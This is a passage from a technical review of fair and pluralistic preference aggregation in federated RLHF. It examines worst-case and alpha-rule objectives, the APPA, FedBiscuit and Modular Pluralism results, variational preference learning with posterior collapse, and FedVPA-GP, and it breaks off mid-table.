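Here $F_k(w)$ is client $k$'s average loss, and the weights $\lambda_k$ add up to 1. The worst possible weights are 1 for the client with the highest loss and 0 for the others, so training minimizes that client's loss.

The algorithm alternates between adjusting the model to lower the weighted loss and raising each client's weight in proportion to that client's current loss. After raising the weights, it corrects them so that they still add up to 1. Besides the usual update, each client only has to report one number, its loss.

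How much worst-case training harms other clients varies. Mohri and colleagues trained a language model on documents and conversations and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Compared with ordinary training, worst-case training lowered perplexity by 11 per cent on documents, from 97.0 to 86.3, but raised it by 26 per cent on conversations, from 62.5 to 78.5. On a dataset of clothing images, it raised accuracy on the hardest class from 71.2 to 74.5 per cent without lowering overall accuracy.

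One of their proofs also shows a weakness in the method. In terms of preferences, suppose one client always prefers answer A and another picks A half the time. The pooled fit predicts A 75 per cent of the time, so the first client's loss is 0.29 and the second's is 0.84. The worst-case fit predicts A 50 per cent of the time, and both losses are 0.69. The second client's choices are coin flips, so no model could get its loss below 0.69. The worst-case fit therefore helps the second client slightly, but it no longer reflects the first client's consistent preference for A.

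A worst-case rule applied to raw losses therefore favours whichever client is hardest to predict. Comparing each client's loss with the lowest loss it could achieve would fix this, and in the example the prediction for A would move to 80 per cent. But the server would have to estimate that lowest loss for every client, which is hard when clients have little data.

Small clients still cause problems. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out that the theoretical guarantee depends on the client with the fewest examples, and is loose when clients have only a few hundred each. When losses are noisy, which client is worst can also change from round to round, and *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2026) warns that training may then oscillate. Mohri and colleagues recommend treating each cluster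 of clients as a single unit when there are many clients.

The approach is still in use. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) also assumes that the true population is a mixture of the clients in unknown proportions, which may differ from their shares of the data.

### Between the average and the worst case

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, found the worst-case objective too rigid and noted that it had only been tried with two or three devices. They borrowed a formula from wireless networks, where engineers divide capacity among users:

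$$\min_w\;\sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}\,F_k(w)^{\,q+1}$$

The $p_k$ are the ordinary client weights. Raising the loss to a power multiplies client $k$'s gradient by $F_k^q$, so at $q=1$ a client with twice the loss gets twice the influence. At $q=0$ the formula reduces to the FedAvg objective, and a large enough $q$ gives the worst-case objective. Across several datasets, Li and colleagues reduced the variance of accuracy between devices by an average of 45 per cent, or about a quarter in standard deviation, without changing mean accuracy.

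When clients have opposite preferences, weighting can't help one group without hurting the other. The figures below are for seven clients who always choose A and three who always choose B, with equal amounts of data. They follow from the formula, for a neutral reference model and policy training with $\beta$ at 0.1. The last column assumes that all ten clients ask equally often.

| Objective | Reward model's prediction for A | B's share of the policy's answers | Answers that suit the client who asked |
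|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg (q = 0) | 70% | 0.02% | 70% |
| q = 1 | 59% | 3% | 69% |
| q = 5 | 53% | 26% | 60% |
| Worst case | 50% | 50% | 50% |

At $q=1$ the reward model looks much fairer, but policy training amplifies the remaining gap, and the minority still gets only 3 per cent of the answers. The worst-case objective gives the minority half of the answers, but only by cancelling the two groups' preferences against each other, and fewer clients overall get the answer they want.

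### Max-min training with pooled preferences

Researchers have applied the worst-case objective to language models using pooled data. In MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues train a separate reward model for each group and update the policy to help the group with the lowest reward. Group Robust Preference Optimization, by Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), adapts a similar approach to DPO, which needs no reward models, and adjusts each group's weight according to its loss. The paper also includes a version of DPO that corrects for differences in the groups' sizes but not in their preferences.

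Srewa and colleagues object that both methods need all the data in one place and concentrate each update on a single group. The second objection applies more to MaxMin-RLHF. A method that gradually shifts weight towards groups with high losses can keep every group in the update, and the federated rule Srewa and colleagues propose works in much the same way.

*First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* argues that maximizing the worst client's reward cannot control safety violations, and adds a separate constraint on the worst client's violations.

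### The alpha rule

Park and colleagues proposed a family of rules for combining the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_N$ that $N$ people give to an answer. A single number $\alpha$ sets how much the rule favours those with low rewards:

$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0 the result becomes the plain average. A large negative $\alpha$ gives the lowest reward (the min rule), and a large positive one gives the highest (the max rule).

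Suppose three groups score answer X at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and all of them score answer Y at 0.6. Averaging picks X, by 0.67 to 0.60. The min rule picks Y, by 0.6 to 0.3, and the max rule picks X, by 0.9 to 0.6. The alpha rule still picks X when $\alpha$ is −1, with a score of 0.63, but it picks Y when $\alpha$ is −2 because X's score falls to 0.59.

The family has a basis in social choice theory. Park and colleagues list six axioms that it satisfies, including symmetry (nobody's identity matters) and translation independence (adding the same constant to everybody's rewards changes nothing). Translation independence does not cover adding a constant to one group's rewards alone, which was the objection to max-min training on Bradley-Terry rewards. Under another of the six, the Pigou-Dalton principle, moving reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one should not make the combined reward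 worse. The formula meets this axiom only when $\alpha$ is zero or negative. At $\alpha=1$, rewards of 1 and 0 combine to 0.62, while 0.5 and 0.5 combine to 0.5.

The experiments provide little evidence about groups of people. Park and colleagues tried five values of $\alpha$ on text summaries, but the three rewards they combined were ratings for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and the only results they present are sample summaries.

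### Alignment scores and the fairness index

The main tests on groups come from two studies by the team behind PluralLLM. In both, groups score the policy's answers to survey questions and the server combines the scores. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, December 2025) is the earlier study. The later one, from April 2026, introduces APPA.

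A group's alignment score is the average score it gives the policy's answers to the test questions. How a group scores an answer depends on the task. Both studies report the mean of the groups' alignment scores and the lowest, called the worst-group score.

When the policy states how opinion is distributed, APPA's score is 1 minus a distance between the policy's percentages and the group's. For GlobalOpinionQA, it uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which treats the options as unordered. OpinionQA's options mostly run along a scale, so APPA uses the Wasserstein distance, which grows the farther probability is misplaced along that scale. Mistaking "very good" for "somewhat good" therefore lowers the score less than mistaking it for "very bad".

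These scores are lenient. If a country's answers split 10, 40, 35 and 15 per cent over four options, an uninformed policy that assigns 25 per cent to each gets a Jensen-Shannon score of about 0.95. Neither study reports the score of a constant even split on the whole test.

The policy earns credit only for options it ranks in exactly the right place. With four options, the places are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points out of 10. A policy that gets the top two right and swaps the others scores 0.7, and a random ranking scores 0.25 on average. If the correct order is A, B, C, D, then B, C, D, A scores zero, although B, C and D are in the right order relative to each other. The studies call this the Borda score, but it is unrelated to the Borda ranking that a pooled reward produces.

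The fairness index measures how equal the groups' scores are on each question, averaged over the questions:

$$FI=\frac{1}{1+(\text{standard deviation}/\text{mean})^2}$$

For a single question, this equals Jain's index, which engineers use to judge how evenly a network serves its users. The index has several faults as a measure of fairness between groups.

- It is 1 whenever the scores are equal, even if all the groups are served terribly. In APPA, a question on which every group gives zero counts as perfectly fair.
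- Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.99, so a large gap hardly registers. The same gaps at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.86, which means that raising everybody's score improves the index without narrowing anything.
- If nine groups score an answer at 0.9 and a tenth scores it at zero, the index is still 0.90.

### How APPA sets the weights

APPA replaces the single $\alpha$ with a separate weight for each group, which it recalculates at every training step. The server keeps a history of each group's scores as a single number, starting at zero. After each batch of answers, it updates this number to 80 per cent of the old value plus 20 per cent of the group's latest average score. If a group's history is 0.60 and its average score for the new batch is 0.70, its history becomes 0.62.

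Next the server turns the histories into weights with a reversed softmax, which gives the lowest history $h_g$ the highest weight:

$$\alpha_g=\frac{e^{(1-h_g)/T}}{\sum_{g'}e^{(1-h_{g'})/T}},\qquad T=0.1$$

At this temperature $T$, a group whose history is 0.1 lower than another's gets 2.7 times the other's weight. For example, histories of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60 give weights of 0.04, 0.07 and 0.88.

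The server then checks the fairness index for the batch. At 0.99 or above it takes a plain average. Below that it combines the scores by

$$\log\left(\frac1N\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\right)$$

With the weights above, X gets 0.13 and Y gets 0.23, so APPA picks Y, as the min rule does. If all three groups had equal histories, APPA would pick X, because one bad answer matters less for a group that has done well so far. The min rule would still pick Y.

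The logarithm and exponentials have little effect. The weights add up to 1 and the scores are at most 1, so every exponent is small and the formula's result is close to a weighted average divided by the number of groups. The division has no effect because the server rescales the rewards in each batch. In the example, the weighted averages are 0.36 for X and 0.60 for Y, which lead to the same choice as the full formula.

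The slight curvature that remains works against the worse-off groups, because APPA's weights are positive and a positive $\alpha$ in Park and colleagues' family shifts the result towards the highest score. For two groups with equal histories, scores of 1 and 0 combine to 0.28, while scores of 0.5 and 0.5 combine to 0.25, so APPA rates the unequal answer slightly higher. All its protection for badly served groups comes from the histories, and a plain weighted average with the same weights would provide that protection more simply.

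### The December 2025 comparison

The earlier study compared averaging, min, max and the adaptive rule on GlobalOpinionQA, with each country as a client and Gemma-2-2B as the policy. The adaptive rule was the same as APPA's except that it switched to plain averaging at a fairness index of 0.9. On the ranking task, with the Borda score as the reward, the results were:

| Rule | Fairness index | Average score | Worst-group score |
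|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Averaging | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Min | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Max | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule had the best average score and the best index, while the averaging rule had the best worst-group score. The study's text gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-group score, but that is its average score. The max rule, which bases the reward on whichever group likes an answer most, matched the adaptive rule on the worst-group score. With two other ranking rewards, max equalled or beat the adaptive rule on both the average and the worst-group Borda score. If the countries' preferences had conflicted seriously, max should have hurt the worst-off group. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that this dataset may make agreement between groups relatively easy.

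On the distribution task, the adaptive rule probably never departed from plain averaging for two of the three distance-based rewards. The policy started with a fairness index of 0.98 on the Wasserstein measure and 0.97 on cosine similarity, both above the threshold of 0.9, so the server would have averaged from the first step. This would explain why, with either reward, the adaptive and averaging runs have identical worst-group scores for Wasserstein distance and for Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings. With the third reward, whose index started at 0.88, the two runs differ. Srewa and colleagues recommend the adaptive rule with a Wasserstein or cosine reward as the default, but in these runs that seems to have been the same as plain averaging.

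The signs of the rewards are also unclear. The study defines its Wasserstein and KL rewards as distances, where zero is a perfect match. A policy trained to maximize them would move away from every group, and the min rule would select the group it served best. But the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.10 to about 0.05, so the code presumably reversed the sign somewhere. The meaning of "min" and "max" in those runs depends on whether it did so before or after combining the groups' scores. The reported minimums are inconsistent too. Before reward training, the "minimum" Wasserstein score is 0.08 against an average of 0.10, so it describes a group served better than average. In the adaptive run it is 0.06 against 0.05, so it describes a group served worse than average. APPA's formulas avoid the sign problem by subtracting the distance from 1.

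### What APPA achieved

APPA's experiments raised the threshold to 0.99 and added OpinionQA and two more models. Each cell below gives the average score and then the worst-group score, both on the measure used as the training reward.

| Task and model | Averaging | Min | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, distribution: Gemma-2-2B | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
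| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, ranking: Gemma-2-2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| OpinionQA, distribution: Gemma-2-2B | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
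| OpinionQA, ranking: Gemma-2-2B | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

APPA has the highest worst-group score in nine of these eleven comparisons, and min has it in the other two. Min also wins the twelfth, Qwen3-0.6B on OpinionQA's distribution task, with an average of 0.823 against APPA's 0.780. Srewa and colleagues attribute this result to the small model's limited capacity.

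The results are least encouraging on OpinionQA's ranking task, where reward training raised the average score for both Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-0.6B but lowered the worst-group score. Gemma-2-2B's worst-group score was 0.318 before training, and it fell to practically the same level under all three rules. Qwen3-0.6B's started at 0.239 and also fell under every rule.

The headline claim is that APPA improves worst-group alignment by up to 28 per cent over averaging. That figure comes from Gemma-2-2B on GlobalOpinionQA's ranking task, where the worst-group score was 0.359 with averaging and 0.461 with APPA. The untrained model scored 0.434, so most of the difference arises because averaging lowered the score. APPA's gain over the untrained model is 6 per cent, about the same as its median advantage over averaging across the eleven comparisons.

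### Whether the weights explain the gains

APPA has a higher average score than averaging in ten of the eleven comparisons. This is somewhat suspicious, because a policy trained to maximize the average should score highest on it if training is complete. The averaging runs may not have reached their best performance, or APPA may have produced a more useful training signal for reasons unrelated to fairness. Averaging left Qwen3-0.6B at 0.726 on GlobalOpinionQA's distribution task, slightly below the 0.730 it had before reward training, so that run evidently failed. Srewa and colleagues report one figure per configuration, without a margin of error.

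The weights were nearly equal in some of the runs where APPA did best. On GlobalOpinionQA's distribution task, Gemma-2-2B's worst-served country started only 0.007 below the average, which at a temperature of 0.1 gives it about 7 per cent more weight than a country at the average. By the end the gap was 0.018, which gives it about 20 per cent more. Yet the fairness index finished at 0.9994 with APPA and 0.9695 with plain averaging. It is hard to see how such a small adjustment, applied equally to every question, could even out the groups' scores question by question. APPA also returns to plain averaging once the index passes 0.99, a level that plain averaging alone never reached.

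Over the same runs, the index rose from 0.939 to 0.999, but the gap between Gemma's worst-served country and the average widened from 0.010 before any training to 0.018 after APPA, though every country in the study's breakdown gained. The index compares groups on each question, while the worst-group score compares their averages over all questions. Groups that lose on different questions can have equal averages.

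That distinction also explains how min can produce a lower worst-group score than averaging, as it did for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B on this task. Suppose one group scores two answers at 0.2 and 0.9, and another scores them at 0.9 and 0.2. Both groups average 0.55. The min rule gives each answer 0.2, so a policy that always scored 0.5 with both groups would earn a higher reward, even though both groups would be worse off on average. Max-min training, as originally defined, compares the groups' average rewards. Neither study tested that version, so APPA's advantage over min is little evidence that it would outperform MaxMin-RLHF or Group Robust Preference Optimization.

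There is still a good case for protecting the worst-off group. Two groups from the previous section want opposite distributions, and every policy between those distributions has the same total distance from them, 0.7. An equal-weight average therefore gives the same score to a policy that matches one group perfectly and a policy halfway between the two, while a worst-group rule selects the halfway policy.

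### Survey prediction and conversation

APPA's training rewards and the targets in its final test come from the same preference predictor, so the test cannot reveal the predictor's errors. If the predictor understates the differences between groups, a single policy will more easily score well for all of them. Srewa and colleagues use predictions because each country answered only some of the questions, but they could have tested the policy on the real answers where those exist.

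The task is very different from a chatbot's usual work. Each prompt tells the model that it is an expert in modelling group preferences and asks how likely "a typical group" is to choose each answer to a question, such as whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union. The prompt doesn't specify the group, and the model replies with a list of probabilities such as 0.65, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05.

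This format protects minorities in a way that conversation does not. A policy that always writes "60 per cent yes, 40 per cent no" mentions the minority in every reply, no matter how sharply training concentrates its probability on that reply. If a resident asks whether the town should ban cars, the same sharpening makes nearly every reply a yes. Fairer weights on the server would help there only if their effect persisted through the sharpening, and neither study tests whether it does. Srewa and colleagues leave long-form answers to future work and consider it an open question how groups should score them.

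## Sorting clients by preference, with clusters or latent variables

Reweighting still gives every client the same policy. If the teacher and the immunologist want opposite answers, the server can try to avoid averaging their judgments. It can sort clients into clusters and train a model for each cluster, or train one model that takes a short numerical description of a client's preferences as an extra input. Researchers call this description a latent variable because the system has to infer it from the client's choices and can't observe it directly.

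### How FedBiscuit forms its clusters

In clustered federated learning, which dates from about 2020, the server keeps several models and each client trains the one that already fits its data best. Wu and colleagues built FedBiscuit on this idea, using FedBis selectors as the models. With $U$ selectors, the objective is

$$\min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_U}\;\sum_k p_k\,\min_u F_k(\phi_u)$$

where $F_k(\phi_u)$ is client $k$'s loss under selector $u$, and $p_k$ is the client's weight. Only the best-fitting selector counts for each client, so a selector that suits immunologists costs the teachers nothing. The clusters must be equal in size, to within one client. $U$ is an odd number (3 or 5 in the experiments) so that a later vote between the selectors cannot tie.

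Training begins with a warm-up. The selectors start as identical copies of a pretrained model, and the server trains each in turn for 50 rounds with the ordinary FedBis procedure. The selectors end up slightly different because different clients happen to take part in each one's rounds. The first sorting of clients relies entirely on these chance differences.

The server then sends all the selectors to every client. Each client measures each selector's average loss on held-out preference pairs and reports the losses. If a teacher reports 0.61, 0.66 and 0.72, the server provisionally assigns the teacher to the first cluster, whose selector has the lowest loss. Some clusters will have too many clients, so the server caps the largest at an equal share, moves the excess clients to selectors that fit them less well, and repeats this until the clusters are even. Wu and colleagues balance the clusters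 because a selector with few clients would overfit or stay untrained but still have a vote.

From then on, each sampled client trains only its own cluster's selector. The server sorts the clients again at regular intervals. With 200 clients and five selectors, each sorting takes 1,000 selector downloads, compared with 10 in an ordinary round.

After training, the server labels pairs of answers for DPO as in FedBis, except that every selector votes on each pair and the answer with more votes is labeled as preferred.

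The number of clients training a given selector varies from round to round, so the server keeps part of the old selector and mixes in the clients' copies according to their weights $p_k$. With 53 equally weighted clients, five sampled per round and three clusters, the printed formula moves a selector only about 3 per cent of the way towards its clients' copies in an average round. Used as printed, the formula would barely change the selectors in the clustered phase after the warm-up. The algorithm also lists a server learning rate that the formula doesn't use, and this may compensate for the small updates.

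### FedBiscuit against FedBis

On the summarization task, plain FedBis won more often than FedBiscuit. The figures are win rates against summaries written by people.

| Selector | Language model | FedBis | Three clusters | Five clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2, 0.5 billion parameters | Gemma-2B | 86.69% | 78.45% | 73.97% |
| Qwen-2, 0.5 billion | LLaMA-2-7B | 89.63% | 83.29% | 82.04% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | Gemma-2B | 77.34% | 83.81% | 83.12% |
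| Gemma, 2 billion | LLaMA-2-7B | 86.22% | 91.32% | 89.93% |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | Gemma-2B | 82.56% | 81.90% | 79.31% |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | LLaMA-2-7B | 91.87% | 90.84% | 90.54% |

Wu and colleagues note that the workers who labelled the summaries had agreed on common standards, so there was little disagreement to sort. That explains why clustering might not help, but not why it lowered Gemma-2B's score by up to 13 points with the Qwen-2 selector. A more likely cause is that each FedBiscuit selector received less training. Every method ran for the same number of rounds, which gave the single FedBis selector 2,500 client updates. Each FedBiscuit selector received about 830 when there were three and about 500 when there were five. This would also fit with three clusters beating five in every row. The Gemma selector still improved with clustering, perhaps because it is harder for a policy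 to exploit the faults of several selectors at once.

The question-answering results are closer. Wu and colleagues tried two language models, each with three sets of prompts and answers for DPO. FedBiscuit beat FedBis in three of the six comparisons with three clusters, and in four with five clusters. LLaMA-2-7B scored highest with three clusters (5.63 per cent, against 5.25 for FedBis), while Gemma-2B scored highest with FedBis (4.58 per cent, against 4.14 for FedBiscuit). These gaps are little larger than the uncertainty on each score, so they are weak evidence for Wu and colleagues' conclusion that FedBiscuit is the better method for question answering.

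These experiments are also a weak test of sorting by preference. The question-answering clients were artificial, made by dividing questions from 18 Reddit topic areas unevenly, so they differed mainly in subject matter. In both tasks an automatic judge scored general quality, so the scores don't measure whether clients in a cluster got answers closer to their own taste.

### The vote and the equal clusters

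Even if clients are sorted perfectly, a minority's preference can be lost when the selectors vote. In the example of seven clients who always choose A and three who always choose B, the best arrangement of three clusters puts four A clients in one, three in another, and the three B clients in the third. Each selector then predicts all of its clients' choices correctly. But the selectors vote two to one for A, so the server records A as the preferred answer, as it would with FedBis. Kim and colleagues likewise criticize FedBiscuit for reducing its selectors to a single consensus to train one language model.

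A cluster can win many votes if different clusters agree with it on different questions, but one that disagrees with all the others on most contested questions loses nearly every time. A two-to-one vote also produces the same label as a unanimous one.

Equal-sized clusters cause trouble earlier, because a small group has to share its selector. Suppose 3 of 20 clients prefer B, and the three clusters have seven, seven and six members. Even if all three B clients are in the smallest cluster, they share it with three who prefer A, and their preferences cancel. With $U$ clusters, a group with less than $1/(2U)$ of the clients is outnumbered even if the server puts all of it in one cluster. That threshold is about 17 per cent with three clusters and 10 per cent with five. More clusters would protect smaller groups, but each selector would learn from fewer clients.

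An obvious fix is to let clusters vary in size, drop the vote and train a policy for each cluster. The policies could share a base model and differ only in their adapters, as the selectors already do. The small group would then get answers from its own policy, but its selector would be trained on little data. Kim and colleagues also later found that group-specific models can be poor starting points for personalization.

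### A separate model for each community

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier, non-federated system that keeps groups separate. Six copies of a seven-billion-parameter model are each fine-tuned on news or social-media text that is left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. A larger language model then uses the outputs of these community models to answer questions, without being retrained.

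How the large model uses the communities' comments depends on the kind of pluralism wanted. For an Overton answer, it summarizes the comments from all the communities. For a steerable answer, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested value or group and bases its answer on that. For a distributional answer, it calculates the probability of each possible answer given each comment separately, then averages the results with weights such as the communities' shares of the population.

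When asked to predict the most common survey answer in a given American demographic group, ChatGPT was right 53.1 per cent of the time on its own and 56.4 per cent with the community models. Feng and colleagues also tried adding a model trained on texts about Asian or African culture. The system's answers moved 5.2 per cent closer to survey results from Asian countries with the first and 6.7 per cent closer to those from African countries with the second, while still matching other countries as well as before. Developers can therefore add a neglected community without retraining the rest of the system. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) uses *Modular Pluralism* as a baseline.

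The user still sees only what the large model includes in its summaries, which on average contained only 51 per cent of the community models' comments. Every community model also has to run for each question and needs a body of text to learn from. That text shows how a community writes, but it is not a record of the answers its members prefer. A person with a few dozen preference pairs could not train such a model, and may not fit any community that already has one.

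### Inferring preferences from a few choices

Variational preference learning (VPL) needs far less from each person. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, add a latent variable $z$ to the reward function:

$$P(A\succ B\mid x,z)=\sigma\big(r(x,A,z)-r(x,B,z)\big)$$

Suppose a single number $z$ measures a client's taste for simple explanations, and the elementary vaccine answer scores $2z$ more than the advanced one. If $z$ is 1 for the teacher and −1 for the immunologist, the same reward function predicts that the teacher will choose the elementary answer 88 per cent of the time and the immunologist 12 per cent. A client's $z$ can also lie between these values, which assigning each client to a cluster does not allow.

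A second network, the encoder, estimates $z$ from several of a user's labelled pairs. It outputs a mean and a variance, so the estimate comes with a measure of its own uncertainty. Training adjusts the encoder and the reward function together to maximize, on average over users,

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_k)}\big[\log P(\text{choices of user }k\mid z)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z\mid D_k)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big]$$

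Here $D_k$ is user $k$'s labelled pairs and $q$ is the encoder's estimate. The first term is high when values of $z$ drawn from the estimate predict the user's choices well. The second is a penalty for moving the estimate away from a fixed bell curve around zero, called the prior. It discourages the encoder from memorizing individual users and keeps the values of $z$ in one region, where a new user's estimate is likely to fall as well. (This $\beta$ is again unrelated to the one in DPO.)

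VPL needs no further training for new users. Each new user judges two to eight pairs from a known set, and the encoder computes their $z$ from those judgments. Group Preference Optimization also uses examples to adapt to a group, but it predicts survey answers, whereas VPL scores free text.

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on UltraFeedback, whose answers GPT-4 had scored for several qualities. They simulated two types of user, one who always chose the more helpful answer and one who chose the more honest, and removed the pairs on which the two agreed. With GPT-2, an ordinary reward model predicted 49.8 per cent of choices correctly and VPL 74.7 per cent. With four types of user, the figures were 53.5 and 61.5 per cent. VPL still outperformed the pooled models when a quarter of the labels it used to infer $z$ were wrong. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that they had to simulate users because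 realistic preference data from diverse people did not yet exist at scale.

### Posterior collapse

VPL can fail without any obvious sign, because the reward function may learn to ignore $z$. The encoder then gives everybody the same estimate, the prior, and the system becomes an ordinary pooled reward model. This failure, called posterior collapse, is a known problem in models of this type and tends to be stable once it happens. When the reward function ignores $z$, any estimate other than the prior incurs a penalty without improving predictions, so the encoder keeps returning the prior. That makes $z$ only noise, so the reward function does best to keep ignoring it.

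Collapse is more likely when a client has little data, because the client incurs the penalty once but gains from a useful $z$ on every contested pair. If a distinctive $z$ adds a penalty of 2 units and reduces the rest of the loss by 0.5 on each contested pair, the total reduction is 15 for a client with thirty such pairs but only 1.5 for a client with three, which is less than the penalty. Federated clients often hold few pairs, and they can't tell from their own data where they stand relative to others.

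But small datasets and heavy penalties cannot fully explain the collapse. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL also collapsed on pooled data. With four types of simulated user, it collapsed at every penalty weight they tried, down to 0.0000003. They suggest that noisy feedback makes the encoder unstable, and that a powerful reward model can predict choices well enough from the text alone. Consistent with the second suggestion, VPL scored 99.7 per cent on a simple dataset about pets with a three-billion-parameter model, but 75.3 per cent with an eight-billion-parameter one.

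The remedy gives each user an imaginary opposite by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in each pair. Training then pushes the encoder to give the two users means with opposite signs and equal variances, which it cannot do if it gives everyone the same estimate. With four user types and the larger model, accuracy was 62.2 per cent, compared with 57.1 for VPL and 57.4 for a pooled reward model.

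Avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee better predictions. With two user types and a suitable penalty, about 90 per cent of the numbers in VPL's $z$ varied between users, but its accuracy was 62.7 per cent, against 62.6 for the pooled model. For the pooled model to be this far above 50 per cent, the two types must have agreed on at least a quarter of the pairs. Chakraborty and colleagues' simulated users also often agreed. The gains that Poddar and colleagues reported came from data without the pairs on which the two types agreed.

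### FedVPA-GP's objective

FedVPA-GP, which *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* introduces, adapts VPL to federated clients. It trains a selector with a latent variable of 32 numbers. Each client minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_i}\Big[\sum_{D_i}\log P(y\mid A,B,z)\Big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q_i\,\|\,p_{\text{mix}}^{(i)}\big]+\lambda\Big(\|z-c_{m(i)}\|^2+\gamma\,\|CC^{\top}-I\|^2\Big)$$

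Here, $y$ records whether client $i$ chose A or B, and $q_i$ is the encoder's estimate for that client. The first term is the loss for poorly predicting the client's choices.

The second term replaces VPL's fixed prior with one built from other clients:

$$p_{\text{mix}}^{(i)}(z)=\sum_j w_j\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_j,\sigma_j^2)$$

Each client that took part in the previous round contributes a normal distribution with its own mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe this in their conference slides as a peek at the other clients' distributions. Client $i$ learns the weights $w_j$ and keeps the underlying parameters on its own device. The Gumbel-Softmax in the paper's title adds randomness to these weights while still allowing ordinary gradient training.

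Suppose each client is represented by a distribution over a single number, with means near 2 for clients who care about helpfulness, means near −2 for clients who care about harmlessness, and all the variances equal to 1. Under the old prior, centred on zero, a helpfulness client incurs a penalty of 2. Under an even mixture of both groups the penalty is about 0.6, and it falls to zero if the client puts all its weight on similar clients. A client with little data can therefore move away from the centre with only a small penalty, provided that others have already done so. If every client has collapsed to the same place, the mixture is concentrated there too and doesn't make it easier to move away.

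The last term, the orthogonal loss, is meant to force the groups apart. It uses $M$ reference points called prototypes, the rows of $C$. After each round the server divides the clients into $M$ equal-sized clusters according to their means, and gives each client a prototype, $c_{m(i)}$. The loss pulls the client's $z$ towards that prototype, while the part weighted by $\gamma$ keeps the prototypes at right angles to one another. The experiments used two prototypes, with $\beta$ at 0.01, $\lambda$ at 1 and $\gamma$ at 0.1, so the pull towards a prototype is weighted much more heavily than the prior.

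The server then trains one policy with DPO. It feeds a client's $z$ into the policy along with the prompt, generates pairs of answers, and has the selector label them using the same $z$. There is no vote, and the same weights can in principle answer the two kinds of client differently. The overhead is small. The added networks have about 0.9 million parameters, each client uploads 256 more bytes per round, and a round takes about 1.18 times as long as in FedDPO.

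### A problem with the printed selector

The selector's formula, as published, seems unable to represent opposite preferences. It calculates scores for choosing A and B from the two answers, then adds a shift that depends only on $z$. For a fixed $z$, that shift favours the answer in one position, regardless of its content.

Suppose the shared scores favour the elementary vaccine answer by 1. If that answer comes first, the immunologist's $z$ must shift the scores by more than 1 towards the second position to make the selector pick the advanced answer. If the elementary answer comes second instead, the same shift adds more than 1 to its lead, and the selector picks the wrong answer for the immunologist. VPL's reward function avoids this because it processes $z$ together with each answer.

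During training, the published algorithm infers $z$ from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers in the same pair whose label it is predicting. $z$ can therefore carry the label itself instead of a lasting preference. With Qwen-2, the smaller of the two base models, training also hides the shared scores half the time, leaving only $z$ to predict the choice. When the server later labels new answers, it has no chosen answer from which to infer $z$, but it can use the client's average $z$, which is fixed. The actual code may let the shift depend on the answers. If it doesn't, the gains reported for FedVPA-GP need another explanation.

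### Helpfulness clients and harmlessness clients

Koo and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF. Half of the clients held only pairs labelled for helpfulness, and the other half only pairs labelled for harmlessness. A GPT-4 model compared each trained model's answers with those of the untrained model, so a win rate of 50 per cent means no improvement. FedVPL, one of the baselines, is VPL with plain federated averaging, the fixed prior and no orthogonal loss. Each cell gives Gemma-2B's win rate for helpfulness, then for harmlessness.

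| Method | 10 clients | 50 clients | 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedDPO | 52.34 / 83.12 | 44.15 / 78.45 | 41.22 / 75.33 |
| FedBiscuit | 51.65 / 82.45 | 46.21 / 78.12 | 43.44 / 76.05 |
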